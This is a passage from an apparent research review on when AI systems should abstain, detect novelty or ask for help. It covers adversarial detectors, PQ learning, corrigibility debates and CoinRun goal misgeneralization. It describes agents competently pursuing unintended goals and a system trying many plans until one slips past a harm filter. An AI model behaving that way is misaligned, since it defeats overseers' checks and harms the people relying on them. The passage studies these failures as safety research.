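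The reverse construction also works. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject every input that has a differently labeled input within ε/2. If an attacker moves x to x̂ at distance ε, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. A robust classifier gives that point x's correct label, y, so the detector either labels x̂ as y or finds the difference and rejects x̂. This detector also needs an exhaustive search, and it rejects some unaltered inputs. If the classifier labels 95% of unaltered pictures correctly but is robust on only 79%, the detector labels only 79% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

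### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check researchers' claims about their detectors. Suppose a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers can change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range. The theorem then implies that a classifier with no option to reject can reach 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79% against changes of that size. Reviewers would have been very suspicious of a classifier that beat the record by 11 points, but the equivalent claim about a detector was much harder to judge.

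The implied classifier is too slow to use, so it might exist without a breakthrough. Tramèr doubts this, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered pictures with their correct labels, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures. It falls short only on new pictures, and nobody knows how to close that gap with computing power alone.

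Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier better than the best known, most of them by a wide margin. One claimed 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the implied classifier would have to beat a record of 30%. Another, for handwritten digits, allowed alterations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one for the other. Most of the researchers tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks, not on attackers who adapt to the detector. Stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

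Results for defenses with mathematically proven robustness fit the theorem closely. The best such classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a distance of 4/255, and a detector was provably robust on 37% at 8/255. With both distances doubled, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector. The detector ran efficiently, so in this case detection was easier, by about the factor of two that the theorem allows.

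All of this applies only when an attacker slightly changes a familiar input and the correct label stays the same. On the garage's telephone line, adding one word can change the correct response, as when "the brakes are soft" becomes "the brakes are not soft". And a question about soft brakes is not a slightly altered booking request. The theorem also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of a sticker-like patch on a picture does not. It ignores computing time too, so a fast detector could still exist for a task where every robust classifier is slow.

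### Abstaining when anything can change

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the restriction to small changes in the input. In one of its examples, a system trained before 2019 to recognize abnormal lung scans later receives scans of COVID-19 patients. A system that must classify every scan can't have an accuracy guarantee here, because the old scans may not determine the correct labels for the new ones.

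Letting a system abstain doesn't solve the problem by itself. An attacker who finds one input that the system accepts and gets wrong can submit it repeatedly until nearly every answer is wrong. To detect this, the learner needs access to the deployment inputs, but not their labels.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner labeled examples from a training distribution P and unlabeled ones from a deployment distribution Q, which may differ from P in any way. A single unknown rule f gives the correct label for every input under both distributions. The learner returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and rejects everything outside S. It succeeds at PQ learning if, with high probability,

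Pr_P[x ∉ S] + Pr_Q[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

The first term is the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs. The second is the share of all deployment inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. This is the same kind of quantity as o × m × b but also counts in-scope errors, so a small value rules out the case where the detector misses exactly the inputs that the model mishandles. The set S is meant to capture the model scope, the inputs that h gets right, rather than the limits the developers intended.

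A simple case shows why the unlabeled inputs matter. Suppose each input is a number, and the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. The training data has "yes" at 4, 5 and 7 and "no" at 2 and 10. Everything from 4 to 7 must be "yes", and everything up to 2 and everything from 10 up must be "no". The learner rejects the numbers between 2 and 4 and between 7 and 10, so it makes no errors on any deployment inputs.

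Now suppose the training data consists of 200 numbers that are all "no". The interval could lie in any of the 201 gaps between and beyond them, and rejecting every gap would mean rejecting almost everything. But if 300 of 1,000 deployment inputs fall into a single gap and no other gap contains more than 10, the learner can reject the crowded gap and answer "no" everywhere else. Since the interval fits inside one gap, at most 10 of its answers are wrong. Without the deployment inputs, the learner would have no basis for choosing which gap to reject.

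### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to any collection of rules that has a finite VC dimension and includes the correct rule f. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps.

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled examples.
2. Look for another rule c in the collection that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted deployment inputs as possible.
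3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, reject all inputs on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on whatever remains.

At the garage, h might classify every call that names a day as a booking. Another rule, that a call is a booking only when it names a day and mentions no fault, fits the training calls equally well. The two rules give different answers for a caller who wants to come in on Friday because of soft brakes. If deployment includes enough such calls, Rejectron rejects them without having to determine which rule is right.

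The correct rule f agrees with h on the training examples, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the accepted deployment inputs, f would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. All the rules agree on the training examples, so Rejectron never rejects one, and it therefore rarely rejects new inputs of the same kind.

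Step 2 needs no special software, only a rule trained on many copies of the training examples with their labels, plus the accepted deployment inputs with the opposite of h's labels. But if calls that mix a booking with a fault make up less than a share ε of the traffic, the algorithm may stop without rejecting them, however dangerous they are.

In an experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lowercase handwritten letters. They then tested them on a mixture of familiar letters and thousands of near-copies of a few letters that the classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, an established method that chooses what to reject without looking at deployment inputs, did very well when the new inputs were capital letters but failed on the repeated errors. A simple variant of Rejectron, which trains a model to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, could keep both errors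 and false alarms low in both tests. (*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends this kind of abstention to sequences of actions.)

### What the guarantee costs

When training and deployment inputs come from the same source, an ordinary learner's error is about d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of labeled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee an error of about √(d/n) when deployment inputs can change arbitrarily, and they prove that for some collections of rules no learner can do better, even with unlimited unlabeled inputs. With d = 10, reaching 1% error takes about 1,000 labeled examples when the source stays the same and 100,000 when it can change arbitrarily. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. With the theorem's constants, the guarantee requires about 60 million examples, though a real system may need far fewer.

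The square root comes from a trade-off between errors and false alarms. If the developer tolerates errors on a share ε of deployment inputs, Rejectron may run for up to 1/ε rounds, and each round adds a rule to the description of the accepted set. A longer description takes more examples to learn, so the false-alarm rate can be as high as about d/(nε). With d = 10 and n = 100,000 examples, tolerating 1% errors can mean up to 1% false alarms, while tolerating only 0.1% errors can mean up to 10%. The two rates are equal when ε = √(d/n).

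So far, nothing limits the share of deployment inputs that the system rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues bound it by

Pr_Q[x ∉ S] ≤ Pr_P[x ∉ S] + TV(P, Q).

TV(P, Q), the total variation distance, is the share of inputs from P that would have to change to turn P into Q. If a fifth of the garage's calls change and the false-alarm rate on familiar calls is 1%, the system rejects at most 21% of the new traffic. If training and deployment have no inputs in common, the distance is 1, and the bound allows the system to reject every input. Such a system makes no errors and satisfies the definition of PQ learning, but it is useless.

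Another bound limits how many familiar calls are rejected. If some kinds of call are at most three times as common in deployment as in training, then rejected calls of those kinds make up a share of deployment traffic no greater than three times the false-alarm rate. The garage can therefore lose coverage on new kinds of call without losing much on its ordinary bookings.

The guarantee also requires the correct labels to stay the same. If the garage starts to service hydrogen vans, the right response to a request for one changes from no to yes, and a learner can't detect that change from unlabeled calls. The collection must also contain a rule that is always right. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, then in some cases no learner can keep both errors and false alarms below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% for η = 1%.

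### Why the two results agree

In Tramèr's theorem, an altered picture is so close to a familiar one that it has the same label. A detector that is reliable around the original therefore contains enough information to recover the label, by searching nearby for a picture it accepts. That search can fail for a scan of a new disease, because there may be no accepted scan nearby, or the nearest one may have a different correct label. The detector can still reject the scan. Abstention is therefore much more useful when familiar cases leave the answer open than when they determine it.

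The learners also have different information, since Rejectron sees the deployment inputs before it decides what to reject. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of this information from the effect of abstention, for small alterations. In the guarantees it compares, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the VC dimension when the learner can't see the test inputs, whether or not it can abstain, but only in proportion to the VC dimension when it can see them. For a VC dimension of 10, these factors are 1,024 and 10. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so better methods may narrow the gap.

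The two advantages also reinforce each other. Suppose some classifier could withstand alterations of size 2. Seeing the test inputs then gives a guarantee against alterations of size 1, and adding abstention raises this to size 3. Palumbo and colleagues reach size 3 by combining Tramèr's reverse construction with access to the test inputs. But their algorithm may fail to find a suitable classifier, and then it guarantees nothing.

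In practice, Rejectron remains vulnerable to small alterations. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) reports that when the variant that compares training and deployment inputs used deep neural networks, attackers could get pictures very similar to ordinary ones past it and cause many errors. The theorem assumes a training method that always finds the best rule in the collection, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

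### The cost in computing

Even for simple rules, finding the best one can take too long, so researchers have looked for an easier task. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner tests a whole set of deployment inputs at once. It either rejects the set or accepts it and supplies a classifier with low error on the deployment distribution. It must accept if the deployment distribution matches the training distribution. A garage could use such a learner to decide each week whether its assistant can still handle the incoming calls.

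Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that TDS learning is no easier than sorting individual calls if the learner has to work for every training distribution. They show how to turn any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner.

If the TDS learner accepts the deployment inputs, its classifier is good enough and there is nothing to reject. Suppose instead that it often rejects them, examining 100 calls at a time and accepting 99% of sets from the training distribution but only 49% of sets from deployment. If we replace the training calls in a set with deployment calls one by one, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by half a point or more. With the other 99 calls held fixed, the learner's decision on the whole set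 gives a little information about whether that one call came from training or deployment.

A method called boosting combines many such weak tests by repeatedly dividing the possible inputs into regions until each region is one of three kinds. In the first kind, the TDS learner accepts, and its classifier handles the calls. In the second, nearly all the calls come from deployment, so the system rejects them, which causes few false alarms. In the third, nearly all the calls come from training, so any answer is acceptable because few deployment calls end up there.

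Klivans and colleagues use the equivalence to rank both tasks as harder than ordinary learning and easier than agnostic learning. In ordinary learning, some rule in the collection is always right and nothing changes between training and use. In agnostic learning, every rule makes some errors, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best one.

PQ and TDS learning can be much harder than ordinary learning. A conjunction, which is a rule such as "the call names a car, names a day and mentions no fault", is easy to learn from ordinary examples. But PQ learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas, which accept an input if it satisfies any one of several conjunctions. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows that no algorithm can learn DNF formulas in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that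 grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that a problem about noisy equations, on which much modern encryption relies, is very hard. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can do PQ or TDS learning of conjunctions in the worst case.

The situation is similar for a halfspace, a rule that accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. Ordinary learning of one halfspace takes polynomial time, but PQ learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as ordinary learning of regions where many halfspaces overlap. Even for two halfspaces, the fastest known method, from *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026), takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2^√n for inputs described by n numbers. It is the first method to improve substantially on 2^n.

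Well-behaved training data removes much of the difficulty. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) assume that every training input is a string of independent coin tosses, while deployment inputs can be anything. PQ learning of DNF formulas then takes little more time than the classic method for ordinary learning. Their algorithm compares averages over the training and deployment inputs and removes the deployment inputs that make the averages differ too much. Telephone calls are nothing like coin tosses, so for the garage this is mostly evidence that the problem is not always as hard as in the worst case.

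Asking questions also helps. Klivans and colleagues show that PQ learning of halfspaces takes polynomial time for any training distribution if the learner can make up inputs and ask for their correct labels before deployment. The learner uses the answers to estimate the direction of the boundary to any desired accuracy, then accepts only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty can't change their label. It doesn't need to see the deployment inputs to learn this rule. At the garage, this would mean inventing odd calls and asking a mechanic how the assistant should treat them. The theorem covers only halfspaces, but it suggests that well-chosen questions can help more than additional ordinary bookings.

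### When several answers are right

The results so far concern questions with a single correct answer. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) shows how much this restriction matters. In its setting, attackers may submit any input, and both they and the defenders have limited computing power, so Tramèr's theorem does not apply.

For classification, they still find a close link between detecting a bad input and answering it correctly. In one of their examples, each input carries its label twice, once in plain text and once encrypted, and the encrypted copy determines the correct answer. A model learns to read the plain copy and does well. An attacker can then pair an encrypted label with an unrelated plain one, which makes the model wrong about half the time. Noticing the mismatch and finding the right answer both require decrypting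 the label, which is infeasible without the key.

A defender can detect some errors by comparing the labels two models give the same input, because if the labels differ, at least one is wrong. This check fails for systems that write text, because two good replies can differ. For example, one good reply to a caller might offer an appointment on Friday at nine, and another might offer Friday at ten.

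Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this open-ended kind in which a defender can handle a bad input correctly without being able to detect it. Each question contains a long, partly finished calculation, and a valid answer carries it further. Encryption can hide how far the calculation has got. Any fixed model fails on questions that are far enough along, and an attacker can find one and encrypt it so that it looks like every other question. But a defender who does extra work on each question can advance the calculation without decrypting it, and so answer correctly without learning which questions were attacks. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes a related result by Gluch and Goldwasser as proof that detection is strictly harder than correction for some generative tasks.

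These tasks show that detecting a bad input isn't always easier than handling it correctly, but they rely on cryptography, and nobody has shown that ordinary chatbot requests behave like them. Where extra thought improves every answer, the effort may be better spent on answering than on deciding which inputs to reject.

### Data and coverage at the garage

Abstention should help with inputs like the brake question. The assistant can't tell from past bookings whether the car is safe to drive, the garage can record its calls, and a mechanic can take over. A useful guarantee is still hard to obtain, because bad responses are rare. In the earlier example, the assistant responded badly to out-of-scope callers in 0.4% of all calls without any detector, so it would already meet a guarantee to keep such errors below 1%.

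Suppose the garage wants errors on at most 0.1% of a recorded batch of calls, and the correct rule belongs to a collection with a VC dimension of 10. If the garage accepts false alarms on only 0.1% of familiar calls, the trade-off d/(nε) implies that it needs about 10 million labeled calls, leaving out constants and logarithms as before. If it accepts false alarms on 5%, it needs about 200,000. The garage can thus avoid most of the labeling by accepting more false alarms, if its mechanics have time for the extra calls.

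## Does spotting relevant novelty require the same knowledge as acting well?

The theorems about abstention assume a fixed set of possible rules, which developers are not given in practice. Researchers have also argued informally about whether noticing that a situation calls for caution takes less knowledge than handling it well. Their arguments rest on premises that hold only for some boundaries.

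### The vase on the counter

Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients. Once deployed, it finds a vase there. The training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot can't learn from it what to do. The data may still be enough to show that the vase is new, since no training scene contained one. Plaut wants the robot to notice this, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

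Asking can be the right choice even when the robot knows very little. Suppose the robot would break the vase by reaching for a mug. A question costs the owner one unit of trouble, and a broken vase costs 100 units if the owner cares about it. If p is the probability that the owner cares, the robot should ask whenever

100p > 1,

which means whenever p is above 1%. It doesn't need to know whether the owner cares, only that it can't rule this out.

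But the figure of 100 isn't in the training data either. Neither the vase nor a new teaspoon appears in the training scenes. If the robot assumes that disturbing any unfamiliar object could carry a penalty of 100 units, it will ask about the teaspoon, the newspaper and the shopping too. To ask only about the vase, it must already have some knowledge of what people value.

### One bit, one fallback, one threshold

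A smaller output doesn't always take less knowledge to produce. Detection is therefore not easier than acting just because a detector only outputs accept or reject, while the system it guards may have to write a paragraph or plan a route. The question "Is this car safe to drive?" has a yes-or-no answer, but answering it takes a mechanic's knowledge. The garage's detector has an easier task only because the question it has to answer is easier.

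The shared fallback provides a better argument, since the garage's detector doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of rejected calls. This works as long as the fallback is acceptable in every case it covers. Standing still suits the robot that has just seen a vase, but not if it is halfway through pouring boiling water. Plaut accepts that some situations require taking a risk and would leave those decisions to a human supervisor, which assumes there is time to ask. If developers add more fallbacks to cover the exceptions, something has to choose among them, and the detector's job becomes more like acting well.

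Developers can also lower the threshold, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer important cases. This helps only if important novelties tend to score higher than harmless ones. Suppose harmless novelties are 50 times as common as important ones, and the detector's scores have the same distribution for both. Lowering the threshold then catches more important cases, but still produces about 50 false alarms for each one.

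### Avoiding harm without knowing what is best

Another argument for "easier" is that once a system meets something new, avoiding a harmful action may take less knowledge than finding a good one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took this position in 2018 in the discussion under Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful while keeping the user in control. Christiano did not want to rest the safety of AI on detailed claims about how it generalizes, but he thought "we can hope to avoid errors of commission on a new distribution", meaning harmful acts rather than failures to do something useful.

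The hope is most plausible for gross harms. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed, quotes him as saying that an AI needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they would not approve of being killed. An AI could be wrong about many human preferences and still get that one right.

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a rough grasp of a concept might be enough for an AI to reject bad actions. A slightly wrong concept of "cat" will usually be good enough to recognize a cat in an unusual picture, but a search for the most cat-like picture possible will tend to find the places where the concept is wrong. Carlsmith thinks rejecting bad actions is more like recognition. An AI relying on a concept that matches honesty throughout its training and departs from it only in strange cases would still behave honestly unless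 it met one of those cases. Carlsmith acknowledges that unfamiliar concepts make such an AI harder to predict.

This tolerance for error shrinks when a system searches for a way past the filter. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 1% of harmful plans, independently of one another. If the system proposes one harmful plan, the filter has a 99% chance of stopping it. If the system tries 100, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and with 1,000 it is above 99.99%. Carlsmith describes the same danger in an AI that pursues a goal hard and looks for the nearest plan that its own prohibitions don't cover.

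A filter on actions can also ignore novelty. The garage could check each of the assistant's replies for any statement that a car is safe to drive. This check works the same way however strange the caller's wording is, because it looks only at the reply. It would stop the assistant from telling the caller with soft brakes to drive home. But the assistant could still book that caller in for Friday without mentioning the brakes, and the caller would drive home anyway. The check would miss this because the reply contains no harmful statement, and noticing what the assistant left out takes some knowledge of brakes.

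### Every input is new in some respect

The main argument for "not easier" is that novelty is everywhere. Suppose each call to the garage has 200 independent features, such as the caller's accent, the length of the pauses and the make of the car, and each feature is outside its usual range in 1% of calls. The chance that a perfectly ordinary call has at least one unusual feature is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

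A detector that rejects every call that is unusual in some way would reject nearly all of them. So it has to give some differences more weight than others, and it needs a basis for choosing those weights.

Even if we count every difference between two things, we still have to decide how much each difference matters. Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s and called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling. If we define a property by the set of kinds that have it, then ten kinds of object allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 properties, and any two kinds share exactly 2⁸ = 256 of them. A duckling is therefore as similar to a swan as to another duckling, unless somebody decides that certain properties count for more.

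Existing detectors do weight some features more than others, though people may not have chosen those weights deliberately. The weights depend on which features a network's training happened to preserve and on the spread of the training data. The question is whether knowing the right weights is the same as knowing how to act well.

### Green cloth and young patients

Suppose a clinic trains a network to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of adults' moles against a blue cloth. The clinic then switches to a green cloth, and a children's ward starts sending photographs. The color of the cloth is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the patient's age matters, partly because children can have harmless growths that look much like melanoma.

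Now reduce each photograph to two numbers, the cloth color c and the apparent age a. Rescale them so that in the training data they are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let a photograph with the green cloth have c = 6 and a = 0, and let a child's photograph have c = 0 and a = −6. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

c² + a² = 36

for both. More examples of the same kind won't separate them, because the training data looks statistically the same if we swap the two numbers. Any score that treats the numbers alike must rate both photographs as equally strange.

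A detector that weighted the numbers by their importance could use

s = w_c c² + w_a a².

With w_c = 0 and w_a = 1, the green cloth scores 0 and the child scores 36. The clinic could get these weights from several sources, each of which has a weakness.

If the correct diagnoses in the training data vary with age among the adults but not with the shade of the cloth, the labels show that age matters and the shade doesn't. But age may make no difference between 40 and 60 and a large difference below 15. The adult photographs would then wrongly suggest that age is irrelevant.

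More varied training data, such as photographs from clinics with cloths of many colors, would show that color is irrelevant, unless the clinic with the green cloth also happened to treat the most serious cases. Green cloth would then predict cancer in the data, and the network might learn to rely on it.

The clinic can recolor the cloth green in photographs that already have a diagnosis and check whether the network's answer changes. Even a difference that shouldn't matter can cause errors. Plaut cites a study by Zech and colleagues in which networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. If the green cloth causes errors, the detector should reject those photographs until somebody retrains the network. The effect of age is harder to test, because making an adult's mole look like a child's doesn't reveal what the correct diagnosis would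 be.

A clinic can ask a dermatologist once, learn that the cloth doesn't matter but the children do, and apply both answers to every later photograph. The detector can store these answers without the medical education needed to give them. The dermatologist has to answer again for each new kind of novelty, and somebody has to notice it before they can ask.

In the abstention theorems, the weights come from the collection of rules, so whoever chose the collection has already supplied the knowledge of what might matter. Rejectron rejects an input when rules that fit the training data disagree about it. It can reject the children if some rules in the collection use age, but it ignores the green cloth if none use the cloth's color, because color then can't make the rules disagree.

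*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem with small language models that choose from a list of options. An early version of the system used an input's distance from familiar texts to help estimate the risk of error. From two practice shifts, it learned that the models were likely to get distant inputs wrong. This held for some new tasks, such as sorting requests into many categories, but the models found another unfamiliar task easy. They also gave wrong answers with high confidence to some knowledge questions that resembled familiar ones. The researchers took distance out of the risk score and used it only to choose which threshold to apply, which made little difference to the results.

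Saeed and colleagues also tested two changes to the answer options. Rotating the order of the options leaves the task as it was, while removing the correct option makes every answer wrong. The distance measure uses only the text of the question, so it gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, a detector has to recognize that the right answer is missing, and for many questions that takes nearly as much knowledge as answering.

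### Boundaries that refer to harm

Developers often want to let an AI do ordinary things by itself but require it to check with a person before doing anything drastic. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, zhukeepa argued that recognizing drastic actions takes a deep understanding of the person.

1. An AI that can't tell which of its actions a person would consider high-impact may make catastrophic errors.
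2. It therefore has to recognize such actions and check them with the person.
3. It learns to do so from examples of low and high impact, so it has to generalize to new cases.
4. To generalize robustly, it needs the concepts that the person uses.
5. To learn those concepts, it has to know how to pursue the person's values in the way that the person does.

If every step of the argument holds, spotting relevant novelty requires the same knowledge as acting well. One of zhukeepa's illustrations is a friend who brings slips of paper with prepared replies to a date. It is easy to explain that the slips are a bad idea, but much harder to explain why in a way that would prevent similar mistakes.

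Christiano disputed the last two steps. He argued that sharing a person's concepts is only one way to generalize well, and that an AI can mostly recognize high stakes from "simple arguments about irreversibility and resource consumption". A person needs little wisdom to see that a contract binding all of their future behavior is a serious matter, even if deciding whether to sign it would take a great deal. For decisions like this one, recognizing the stakes requires less knowledge than acting well.

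The coffee robot shows where these signs fail. Grinding coffee beans is as irreversible as breaking a vase, and a robot that checked every irreversible step would stop too often to be useful. Plaut prefers "irreparable", because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. That is closer to what we care about, but judging whether damage is irreparable again requires knowing what people value. Whether a new vase repairs the damage, for example, depends on whether the old one was a present from the owner's mother.

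Some harms show no physical sign. Christiano conceded that an AI could destroy something of value because it failed to recognize a decision as morally important, for example if it ran simulations of minds that suffer. He classed this as a moral error, separate from the problem of building an AI that tries to do what its users want, but a boundary detector that didn't flag the decision would still have missed a relevant case.

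Armstrong (2018) argued in *The limits of corrigibility* that, outside a few simple examples, a strong form of corrigibility requires working out human values, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. Armstrong has since argued that AI systems must learn to extend human concepts and values to new situations themselves, because they will face situations that no human has faced and nobody can supply the right decision in advance. The world also doesn't correct mistaken values the way it corrects mistaken predictions. If the concept "human" doesn't help an AI predict events, the AI can drop it and predict just as well, but its values still need something in its place.

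Detecting novelty and acting well are still separate tasks in this case. In Armstrong's account, people first recognize that a situation doesn't fit, then find the concepts that describe it properly, and only then weigh them and reach a verdict. Armstrong considers the first step valuable on its own, because a system that can do it can stop or call a person. But the system has to recognize that something is new in a way that matters, and a poor description can hide this. If someone describes a plucked chicken as a small, pale fellow who is too stupid to be human, a listener who hears only those words will reasonably conclude that the fellow is human.

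Plaut warns that a supervising AI can misgeneralize. That warning applies to every detector in this dispute, but it doesn't show that a detector needs as much knowledge as the system it guards. Carlsmith's earlier essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the harder version of the problem as "generalization without room for mistakes", where an AI must reject catastrophic options and developers can't safely test this directly.

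The knowledge may also be less scarce than it was in 2018. Zhukeepa doubted that an AI that started out very different from a human could learn a person's concepts without being much smarter than the person. Carlsmith notes that current models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as harm and honesty early. A detector built on such a model might already have most of the knowledge it needs, even if it needs a great deal. It would still have to use that knowledge, and Llama-3.3 refused most disguised off-task requests only after a reminder of its instructions.

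### Knowing what matters and knowing what to do

Knowing which features of a situation matter can take far less information than knowing the right response to them. Suppose each situation has 100 yes-or-no features, and the right response, also yes or no, depends on only ten of them. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten features from 100, so it takes about 44 bits to specify which ten matter. Those ten features have 1,024 possible combinations, so a complete table of the right responses takes 1,024 bits, one for each combination.

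A detector with the list of ten features doesn't need the table. It ignores the other 90 features, accepting a situation if training included the same combination of those ten and rejecting it otherwise. It therefore never accepts a case that the training labels don't settle. Without the list, it would have to match all 100 features, which have about 10³⁰ combinations, so it would reject almost everything.

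Even a short list of the features that matter can be hard to find. If a feature never varied in training, the data contains no evidence about its importance. If features matter only in combination, a developer who tests them one at a time may see no effect from any of them.

How much knowledge a detector needs therefore depends on what its boundary refers to.

| The boundary refers to | What the detector needs to know | Compared with acting well |
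|---|---|---|
| A measured condition, such as place or time | The measurement | Much less |
| A subject, such as appointments | What belongs to the subject | Less in clear cases, sometimes as much near the edge |
| Signs of high stakes, such as large payments | The likely physical or financial effects | Less, but it misses harms without such signs |
| Differences that could change the right response | Which features matter | Often less, but training data may not reveal it |
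| Gross harm | A rough idea of what people value | Less |
| Subtle harm | What the people affected value, in detail | About as much |
| Whether a yes-or-no answer is correct | The correct answer | As much |

Developers can sometimes replace a boundary that takes a lot of knowledge to detect with one that takes less. For example, a garage that wants to catch dangerous faults could send every caller who mentions any fault to a mechanic. The detector then needs knowledge of English but not of cars, though the mechanics will also get calls about squeaky wipers. But a caller booking a routine service may mention that the brake pedal goes down further than it used to, and put this down to the cold. The caller doesn't think of this as a fault, and a detector without knowledge of brakes may not flag it either.

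## Agents that must decide when to stop or ask for help

The detectors discussed so far judge one input at a time, and at the garage nothing carries over from one caller to the next. An agent takes many actions in a row, and each action helps determine what it meets next. It can therefore leave its deployment envelope gradually, without any single step looking wrong. Suppose the garage lets its assistant rearrange the calendar. To fit in an urgent booking, the assistant moves one appointment, which displaces another, and 20 moves later it has reshuffled the whole week, even though each move was permitted.

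Errors also accumulate. An agent that errs on 1% of steps, independently, completes a 100-step task without an error 37% of the time. After its first error, it may be in a situation that its training never covered, where it errs more often. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a detector that wrongly stops the agent on 1% of steps interrupts 63% of 100-step tasks.

Interrupting the assistant can also do damage. To move an appointment, it may cancel the old slot before booking a new one, and if the detector stops it in between, the caller has no appointment. Stopping too late is also dangerous, because the system can't recover from some states. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and can't retrieve it. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and calls for help if the robot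 enters one anyway. On a set of control tasks, it needed less help than existing methods.

*YRC-Bench* (2025) poses a general form of the problem, in which a novice must either act or hand control to an expert at each step. The novice has already mastered its training tasks without needing the expert, so its training contains no examples of when asking helps.

### The coin at the end of the level

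CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to jump over gaps and avoid monsters to reach a coin. Researchers use it to study reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

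The goals of getting the coin and going right fit the training levels equally well, and the agent had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but it pursues a goal its developers did not intend. When they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right all 114 times it got that far.

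An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following and got a large negative reward, though doing nothing would usually have earned it 0 or 1. An agent that noticed something odd and stopped would have done better, even without knowing the right order.

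In CoinRun, some researchers had the agent ask for help, and others tried to train an agent that goes for the coin wherever it is. Their work allows a direct comparison between detecting the unfamiliar case and handling it well.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent with the coin always at the right and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 test levels, and the expert chose the next action whenever a detector fired. The researchers varied each detector's threshold to compare detectors that fired equally often.

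Five of the detectors requested help based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for instance when its most probable action had a low probability. The agent did better with these detectors than with none. But most of the requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin.

Two other detectors used Deep SVDD, a standard method that learns a compact region around the training observations and scores new ones by their distance from its center. One took the screen image as input, and the other took the activations in a late layer of the agent's network. Both did better than the uncertainty detectors, but neither beat a rule that asked for help at random moments. The uncertainty detectors did clearly worse than that rule.

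Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible by training two helper policies directly on the test levels, with reward, to decide when the expert should take over. No developer could do this before deployment, but it gives an upper reference point. Both helpers did far better than every detector, and better than the expert playing alone. The helper that was given the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that was given only the agent's activations called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second helper had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay and where the expert could choose a good landing.

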